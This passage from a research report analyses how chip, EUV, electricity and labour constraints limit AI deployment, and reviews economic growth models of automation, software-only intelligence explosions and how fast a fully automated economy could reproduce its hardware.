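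The ceiling also limits electrical power rather than computing power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Matching the computing power of one H100, which uses 700 watts, takes about 1,270 watts with A100s and about 410 with Google's TPU v6e, according to the chip specifications in Epoch AI's data. If efficiency keeps improving like this, 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 will do several times as much computing as 200 gigawatts of today's chips.

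A lack of money clearly doesn't limit the number of EUV machines. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt of data centre capacity in a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the capacity itself costs around $50 billion. The same machines can make chips for another gigawatt the next year. AI companies could easily pay double for them. Patel, too, attributes the limit to specialised supply chains and cautious suppliers.

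Patel estimates that the world is now adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI capacity a year. If additions start at 25 gigawatts in 2026 and AI systems' power use per wafer stays the same, annual additions would reach about 70 gigawatts in 2030 in the low case and about 155 in the high case. EUV machines could support either, though the high case would leave little EUV time for anything else.

### The electricity those chips would need

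These gigawatts include only the power that the servers draw. Patel adds 20–30% for cooling and losses in transmission and conversion. At 25%, his 200 gigawatts of chips would need 250 gigawatts of electricity. He also notes that power plants do not run at full capacity all the time and that grid operators want about 20% in reserve. If plants deliver 90% of their rated output, then with that reserve the chips made in that one year would require about 333 gigawatts of generating capacity, a third of the American grid.

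The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, expects far less. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. Their average power use would rise from 55 gigawatts to 114, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, or 44 gigawatts.

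The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with Patel's numbers. If chipmakers supply 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026 and those chips run at 70% of full power on average, they will use about 22 gigawatts, including cooling and losses. One year of chips would take up half the increase the IEA expects for AI over five years. Either the IEA's projection is much too low, or many of the chips that fabs could make will have no data centre to run in, or companies will buy fewer than they now plan. The IEA lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the causes of slow growth. It expects some planned data centres will never be built, because projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

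### Why Patel expects chips to run out first

Power plants, like chips and fabs, are reproducible capital, but companies have more ways to produce electricity than to print a 3 nanometre circuit. Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, but Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment in all. Some adapt aircraft engines, and others sell ship engines, piston engines or fuel cells. Data centre owners can also combine solar panels with batteries. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to have on-site generation, which avoids the wait for a grid connection.

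These alternatives cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thinks data centre owners could pay up to $3,500. The difference is $2 billion per gigawatt, while a gigawatt of compute rents for $10–13 billion a year by his figures. Leaving aside the cost of fuel, an owner who gets the chips running about two months sooner recovers the difference.

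Data centres also take less time to build than fabs. Amazon has built some in as little as eight months, Patel says, whereas a fab takes years. Google has had the buildings and power for its data centres but not enough TPUs to fill them. Patel says it has had to install many Nvidia GPUs as a result.

### Why power could still become the limit

Patel's argument is weaker if growth is very fast, because he compares the number of chips made each year with the total power available. He expects the alternatives to provide hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade. That would be plenty in the low case, but if each year's new chips needed 200 gigawatts, they would use it up in a year or two.

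Makers of power equipment also have waiting lists. SemiAnalysis has estimated that the three large turbine makers could produce about 60 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, and data centres are not their only customers. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Elon Musk has said that the waiting list for one type of turbine blade runs beyond 2030. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a data centre, commonly take two years or more to arrive. Turbine makers can build more factories, but they went through a boom and bust in the early 2000s, so they have some of the same reasons to be cautious as memory makers.

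Skilled workers are scarce too. About 5,000 people worked at the peak on the 1.2-gigawatt data centre that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, many of them electricians, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". He expects developers to ease it by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling equipment.

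A power shortage would affect the United States most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share continues, the chips sold from 2027 to 2030 would add about 200 gigawatts to American electricity demand in the low case and about 360 in the high case, assuming no older chips retire.

Patel thinks the existing grid could supply about 200 gigawatts of that. Grid operators reserve roughly a fifth of their capacity for a few hours of peak demand each year. If batteries and small gas plants covered those hours, data centres could use that capacity the rest of the year. The 200 gigawatts would just cover the low case, but Patel admits that the regulatory side "is not easy". The high case would also need about 160 gigawatts from new plants within four years.

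The evidence so far suggests that chips limit the industry as a whole more than power or buildings do, though not everywhere. Patel says that construction delays have held back several cloud companies, and Broadcom's chief executive was unsure in September whether customers would have data centres ready for more chips. High rents for H100s could result from either kind of shortage, because an installed H100 already has a power supply. Unused equipment is better evidence. Finished chips piling up in warehouses would indicate a shortage of power or buildings, while data halls with electricity but no servers would indicate a shortage of chips.

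## How scarce computing power affects the pace of automation

New chips let AI systems do more work, but not necessarily new kinds of work. Epoch AI's growth model *GATE* (2025) separates the two. The extensive margin of automation is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, which grows when developers train better models. The intensive margin is the number of "digital workers" available to do those tasks, which grows when cloud companies install more chips. Even when AI can do a task well, people will keep doing much of it if there are too few chips to run the AI wherever the task comes up.

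### How much work the chips could do

A simple formula gives the size of the AI workforce:

AI work-hours available = compute for running models ÷ compute per hour of equivalent work

An hour of equivalent work is whatever would take a skilled person an hour.

The first input is easier to estimate. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it has about 40 million in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. If the whole world splits its compute the same way, about 20 million H100-equivalents run finished models, which makes 480 million H100-hours a day. This is a rough guess,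 since many chips belong to companies that use them for other things, such as recommendation systems.

The second input is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same output would match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

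Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI was running its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so the median implies 0.2 H100-hours for each hour of work. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates 0.5 H100-hours from the prices AI companies charge.

| H100-hours per hour of work | Basis | AI workers in late 2026, at eight hours a day |
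|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 17 million |
| 0.5 | Milkweed's estimate | 120 million |
| 0.2 | Epoch AI's median | 300 million |
| 0.005 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 12 billion |

The last figure is larger than the world's population, so it mostly shows how uncertain the conversion is.

More recent data support the first three rows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwells made up about 40% of all AI compute and could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The lower figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which resemble the work of an agent on a long task. If other chips produce as many tokens per unit of compute, capacity has since grown 3.4-fold (Epoch AI's yearly rate), and half of it runs models,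 the lower figure implies a total of about 2.1 billion tokens a second, or 184 trillion a day. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, that is enough to do the work of 23 to 230 million workers.

A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 20 to 300 million workers. Milkweed estimates that there are roughly a billion human knowledge workers. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nothing else changed, AI could match all their hours in about one to four years. A chip shortage could therefore delay the automation of office work by a few years, but probably not by decades.

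The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and it varies with the kind of task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only 6.8 million digital employees, but estimates that each could write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Agents that click through ordinary desktop software are no faster than people and need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work "poorly measured", and the table supports this.

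### Which tasks get the chips first

When there are too few chips for every use, the highest bidders get them. In this invented example, the world has 20 million chips.

| Use | Chips it could fill | Value of an hour on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | 5 million | $20 |
| Coding agents | 10 million | $8 |
| Customer service | 10 million | $3 |
| Video clips | 30 million | $1 |

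With 20 million chips, research and coding get all they need, customer service gets half of what it could use, and chips rent for $3 an hour. With 30 million, the rent would fall to $1 and AI could handle all of customer service. But if AI companies doubled their research while the supply stayed at 20 million, research and coding would use every chip. People would take over customer service again, even though AI would be no worse at it than before.

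AI companies seem to value their own use highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Usage has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's own costs are lower than these prices, but if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, the prices are a fair measure of what it gave up.

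Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee have little reason to use less when chips are scarce, so the company has to ration by quota.

Epoch AI expects computing power to become scarcer. It estimates that demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that all software engineers who use AI daily come to use it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Demand has been growing about tenfold a year, while supply has grown only 3.4-fold. At these rates, even if supply were five times demand today, demand would catch up in about 18 months. Epoch AI thinks the largest models would then be used for the most valuable work, such as coding, while everyday users would move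 to smaller ones.

So far, though, chip prices do not seem to be why people still do most of these jobs. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. AI would have to become at least five times as expensive before an employer saved money by choosing the engineer. Companies that still rely on people for this kind of work are more likely to be worried about errors, or to need someone to direct and check the agents.

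### Compute per task is falling, but use is growing faster

Developers can get more work from the same chips by reducing the compute each task needs. One method is to serve many users together. To produce a new token, a rack of chips has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack serving hundreds of people at once can read the weights once for all of them. Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

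The largest savings come from smaller models that match older, larger ones. In 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year. Epoch AI found declines of between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, in prices from April 2023 to March 2025 (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*). Better chips and lower profit margins explain part of the decline, so compute per task fell by less than the price.

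Even at the slowest of these rates, chips would soon stop limiting the automation of a fixed set of tasks. If the compute needed per task fell ninefold in a year while total compute grew 2.6-fold, AI could do 23 times as much of the same work.

Prices may be falling more slowly now. Kimi K2.6 performs about as well as GPT-5 did in August 2025 and costs $4 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5, a drop of only 60% in a little under a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and Kimi may not be the cheapest model at that level.

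Efficiency gains in frontier models do not always lower customers' costs. Towards AI's *GPT-5.5 Moves Codex Into Real Work* cites tests in which GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4. Each token cost twice as much, so the full set of tests cost 20% more.

#### Do users spend the savings on more AI?

If a task needs only a tenth as much compute but people use AI more than ten times as much, total demand for chips rises, which economists call a rebound effect. AI use seems to have grown well over tenfold. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold.

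Part of the increase comes from people giving agents longer jobs and running several at once. Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other agent work. More than 10% of its users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's staff are unusual, since they have early access to the best tools and work for the company that owns the models, but Codex use outside the company also grew quickly.

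Efficiency gains have not reduced the need for chips at Anthropic, one of the companies best placed to achieve such gains. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Much of that money went to serving new customers and to training, so the increase doesn't show that each task now takes more compute.

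### What growth models assume about hardware

Economists were discussing such limits before chips became so scarce. In a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. They judged most unlikely to be decisive, but listed physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions. Later models differ mainly in how they treat those bottlenecks.

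#### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh assume that AI's abilities grow at a steady rate whatever happens to hardware. Their scenarios differ in how hard the remaining tasks are.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, along with output growth of about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
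| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks in the first few years, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Whether wages rise or collapse depends on how fast AI automates tasks relative to how fast the capital stock can grow. With the paper's parameters, the capital stock can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If AI automates less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain, wages keep rising. They rise fastest, at 18% a year, when AI automates 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, capital can't keep up and wages collapse. If chipmakers and other suppliers could expand the capital stock by only 10% a year, wages would collapse once AI automated more than 10% of the remaining tasks each year.

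In the fourth scenario, AI initially takes over so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce. As households keep investing and AI's progress slows, labour becomes scarce again by about year 9. The recovery therefore needs both a long tail of difficult tasks and enough new capital.

The timing of events in the four scenarios is less reliable than their order, because in all four, firms can immediately move existing capital into newly automated tasks. If firms had to wait for new chips, wages would both fall and recover later.

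#### GATE: compute determines what AI can do as well

In GATE, AI's abilities depend on investment in chips, fabs, data centres and research. These provide "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers divide it between training, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, and running models, which increases the number of digital workers. The extra output then funds more investment. A chip shortage slows growth in both the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers, whereas in Korinek and Suh's scenarios AI would keep learning new tasks despite a shortage.

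Epoch AI's model represents the difficulty of expanding quickly as an adjustment cost, an extra charge for adding capital in a hurry. This fits some of the evidence, such as customers paying to reserve supply. But the model implies that enough money can always buy faster growth, and TSMC can't get another EUV machine in 2027, however much it pays, if ASML has no room to assemble it. The model is probably a better guide to the 2030s than to the next two years.

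GATE also has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit. The planner doesn't limit investment for fear of a slump in memory prices or charge as much as buyers will pay. Users of the model can, however, add uncertainty about how much AI will be able to do. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out limits on training data and treats progress in algorithms as a single number.

#### Restrepo: wages and the price of compute

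Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* assumes that AI can eventually do any work, given enough compute. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, sets out the central equation:

work done on a task = human labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute that replaces one unit of human work. A firm will not pay a worker more than the compute would cost, so

wage ≤ α × price of compute

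If half an H100-hour could replace an hour of someone's work, and an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that person could earn at most $1.50 an hour. A chip shortage that doubled the rent would raise the limit to $3, and an algorithm that halved the compute needed would bring it back to $1.50. Most people earn far more because AI can't yet do everything their jobs require. Restrepo finds that in the long run, wages settle at the cost of the compute that could replace people, and labour's share of income approaches zero because compute keeps growing while the number of workers does not.

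Bara changes the assumption about physical work. Robots may need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for tasks such as handling objects, compared with 10¹¹ to 10¹³ for a language model that reasons. If AI can never do some essential physical tasks, output depends on compute for thinking and on people for the rest:

growth in output = (1 − β) × growth in compute + β × growth in labour and its productivity

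Here β measures the importance of physical work. If β is one half and labour doesn't change, 20% more compute raises output by about 10%, and workers still receive half of all income.

That fixed share follows from an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive and physical work. If the elasticity is lower, as most estimates for capital and labour suggest, output approaches a limit, workers' share rises towards 100%, and more chips add very little. Bara's example also gives dates for automation, but they are based on an estimate of the world's compute per second mistakenly used as a yearly figure, which understates the annual total about 30-million-fold.

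#### Reading growth from investment

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending to estimate AI's effect on growth. Five large American technology companies invested $381 billion in 2025 and expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026. If the companies expect at least to break even, this spending implies that AI has made their capital much more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the productivity gain would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further advances follow.

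The estimate does not adjust hardware spending for price changes, because general inflation is small. But memory prices have risen much faster than general inflation, so part of the extra spending has gone to higher prices rather than more hardware. If the capital stock has grown by less than the spending suggests, the productivity gain that explains its growth is probably smaller too.

### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

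If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they might find better algorithms that let the same chips run more or better automated researchers. Those would then find still better algorithms. If each round came faster than the one before, AI could improve enormously before anyone built another fab. People who study AI call this a software-only intelligence explosion. It would make the chip shortage far less important, at least for cognitive work.

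The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. A lab can't be sure that a new training method works until it tries it, often on a large model. If researchers and chips are hard to substitute for each other, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

#### What determines whether progress explodes

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, model AI labour as software quality multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip. They find that growth explodes if

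0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) > 1

where each f is the share of that activity that AI has automated. The weights depend mainly on how fast ideas become harder to find. Hardware research has a weight of 5 because chip designers have kept finding large improvements for decades.

If everything else is zero, fully automating software research brings the total to almost exactly 1. The weight of 1 is a rounded compromise between estimates of 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software. Each round of improvement is slower than the last at 0.825 and faster at 1.3. Data on chess software are weak evidence of what will happen to language models.

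In this model, research uses chips only to run AI researchers, and experiments need none. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly makes the same simplification. It models when AI thinking can replace human thinking given a fixed stock of chips, but leaves out the compute for experiments. Neither model can therefore be used to answer the objection about experiments.

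#### Estimating how far researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tackle the objection directly. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, researchers)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. φ measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. σ, introduced at the start of this report, is the elasticity of substitution in F, here between compute and researchers.

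| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion with a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The last condition is very demanding, because if φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, so the argument depends on σ. For example, if the number of researchers rises 100-fold while compute stays the same, and the two have equal weight, effective research rises about 35-fold when σ is 2.6, twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is zero.

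To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make an explosion possible.

A second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, a test on a nearly full-size model takes more compute, so even cheap chips may buy fewer useful tests. Measured this way, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

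The two versions differ by much more than the statistical error in either, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. There are only 27 observations, and labs rarely disclose their research compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different, this would distort their estimates only if it also changed over time. Epoch AI had estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one third.

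The assumption weakens the second version most. It makes the number of full-size experiments constant by construction. It also makes research compute, the outcome variable in the regression, a fixed fraction of training compute, an explanatory variable. Almost any data would fit such an equation well, so the near-zero estimate is weak evidence that chips will hold research back. The first version has better data, but it ignores the size of the models that researchers have to test.

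#### Smaller experiments and more chips for research

Those who expect fast progress often reply that good researchers learn a lot from small experiments, but this reply works only if AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. If a lab can predict a full-size result from a test at a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility and find that it does not change the condition for an explosion, because a one-off 1,000-fold gain eventually runs out.

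AI companies can also get more chips for research without new fabs. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb much more of the rest. Taking every other chip would have given the five developers about two and a half times as much computing power. They could also free chips for research by serving fewer customers. Both options would help for a while, at other users' expense.

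#### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

By mid-August, the agents used by OpenAI's researchers were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. That month, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record, counting only researchers who ran any. OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a great deal, so the record could be due to the agents, the added compute, or both. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

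On 7 August, for security reasons, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new Astra model. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class work in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If OpenAI had been short of ideas or staff rather than chips, much of that capacity would probably have stood idle. Researchers seem to have had other experiments waiting, although some of these may have been less useful than the work they replaced.

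There is less evidence on whether this speeds up progress. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote in July that most benchmarks of AI research lack a good human comparison, and that their problems are often simpler than the work at leading labs. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI are also very hard to run. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so faster progress alone would not show that extra AI labour can replace chips.

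AI systems have not taken over the whole job either. In the six months to July, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Udinmwen reports that by November the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. Improving that software is one of the main ways to get more work out of existing chips.

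## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its hardware

AI will still need factory-made chips, however fast its software improves. Korinek expects no scarce input, aside from minerals and energy, to hold back growth once machines can replace labour everywhere, but he does not say how quickly the machines could multiply. If robots and AI did all the work, including making more robots and chips, how long would they take to double the stock of hardware?

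### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. At this maximum, all industries grow at the same rate, because they supply one another and any that fell behind would soon slow the rest.

Take an invented economy with only two products, chips and machines. Robots count as machines, and nobody consumes anything. Each industry has to keep some of both products in use:

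| To produce one unit a year of | Chips in use | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.5 | 3 |
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 |

If the economy makes c chips and m machines a year, it uses 0.5c + 0.5m chips and 3c + m machines. A tenth of each stock wears out every year. The year's output has to replace that tenth and also enlarge the stock by the growth rate, g:

c = (g + 0.1) × (0.5c + 0.5m)

m = (g + 0.1) × (3c + m)

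Let r be the number of machines made for each chip, m/c. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

r = (3 + r) / (0.5 + 0.5r), or r² − r − 6 = 0

The only positive solution is r = 3. Putting it into the first equation gives 1 = (g + 0.1) × 2, so g = 0.4. The economy can grow by 40% a year if it makes three machines for every chip.

As a check, if the economy makes 100 chips and 300 machines, it has 200 chips and 600 machines in use. Of these, 20 chips and 60 machines wear out, so the stocks grow by 80 chips and 240 machines, or 40% each.

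If chipmaking needed six machines per chip instead of three, the same calculation would give a growth rate of 30%. Doubling one requirement lowers the growth rate by much less than half because the other requirements stay the same.

The starting mix of chips and machines also matters, because an economy with too few machines may have to make fewer chips at first to have a lot of them eventually. Suppose it begins with 200 chips and 200 machines, which is far too few machines. The quickest way towards the right mix is to use every machine to make more machines. After a year it has 380 machines but only 180 chips, since it made no new chips and some old ones wore out.

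### What the American data imply

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does the same calculation for 398 American industries. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, adds the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, output would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year. It would be 84% higher after one year and would double in 1.1 years. If plants also ran at full capacity within their existing shifts, the rate would be 0.77 and output would double in about 11 months. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the rows above it.

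| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Full capacity, existing shifts | Day and night, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Robots and compute cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Equipment takes one month to enter service, buildings six | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

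Even in the last row, output doubles every two to three years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains why today's economy grows much more slowly. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Companies have little reason to build many more factories because they could not find workers to staff them.

Robots barely lower the reproduction rate because they cost little compared with the wages they replace. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a $100,000 robot that earns its owner $250,000 a year, which gives a payback time of under six months. Both calculations use today's wages, so they are more accurate for the first robots than for the hundred-millionth.

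Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a rough estimate from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. By Binder's figures for a server with eight H100s, an hour of work would take about 0.27 H100-hours, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.2. If both computing needs and robot prices were ten times as high, the growth rate with plants running as they do now would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and output would double in 2.1 years.

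*The Industrial Explosion* uses other methods and tentatively suggests that robots could double in number in about a year by building more robots with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Starting from today's mix of industries

The American economy in 2017 was far from the mix of industries that grows fastest. Machinery made up 1.1% of output and electronics another 1.1%, compared with 17.1% and 6.4% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if AI could suddenly do all the work. The calculation divides the economy into 71 industries and requires that people's consumption not fall.

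Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Every other sector needs energy, so Binder uses the utilities' doubling time as a rough measure for the whole economy.

| Utilities' output | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
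| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times hold only if new capital starts producing as soon as it is built. With a half-year delay and half of all output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if plants run day and night, and the second takes another 2.3. Saving more than about 70% of output does not make doubling faster, because at that rate the industries that make machinery and buildings are already expanding as fast as they can. Converting existing assets saves a few months at most, because many of them are houses, which can't be used as factories.

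The amount of early investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler model, investors build a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if they put 13% of GDP into the sector each year, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%. A sector that keeps doubling needs only about seven extra doublings to make up for starting 130 times smaller.

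### How a delay slows self-expanding growth

Binder's delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings are short compared with the several years a fab takes. To see how much the length of the delay matters, suppose an economy makes only machines, $100 of machines makes $80 of new ones a year, and nothing wears out. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year.

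Now suppose a new machine takes a year to install. The machines that start work today were made by last year's stock. If the stock grows steadily at rate g, last year's stock was e^(−g) times as large as today's, so

g = 0.8 × e^(−g)

We can solve this equation by trial and error. With g = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.44, so 0.6 is too high. With g = 0.4, it is 0.54, so 0.4 is too low. The two sides match at g = 0.49. In general, g = a × e^(−gT), where a is the rate without a delay and T is the delay in years.

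| Delay | Growth if a = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth if a = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 27 months | 0.43 | 19 months |

Making machines twice as productive shortens the doubling time by less than a third if there is a three-year delay, compared with half if there is no delay.

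The relevant delay is shorter than the construction period because a builder pays for materials and machines gradually. Binder assumes it is roughly half the construction time. Fabs are more complicated because most of the money goes to tools that arrive late in construction and then have to be qualified and gradually brought up to higher output. Two years is a reasonable guess for the delay at a fab built today.

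The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delay and gets a rate of 0.68 a year with plants running day and night. It allows 90 days for making an advanced wafer and assumes that advanced AI could cut this to a third. It leaves out waiting lists because a long queue for a machine does not mean the machine takes long to make. This omission is reasonable once toolmakers have expanded, but the queue for EUV machines would still delay growth in the first few years.

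In the third part, Binder also lets production methods change, and his central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year. Older factories used more workers and less equipment, which would suit an economy where labour is nearly free. These results are more speculative. Some depend on an AI model's guesses, not measurements, of how cheaply engineers could redesign each type of equipment. Robots and computers still have to be made with 2017 methods, because nobody in 1947 knew how to make them.

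### Would leading-edge chips keep up?

Some readers of the study objected that chipmakers could hardly double leading-edge production every year with today's technology. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could "compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production".

He replies that at a growth rate of 0.59, the economy becomes 3.25 times as large in two years. If a fab takes two years to become useful, chipmakers have to start building today for that larger economy, so fabs cost about three times as much relative to current output as they would without the delay. Data centres take only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so the economy could easily afford this.

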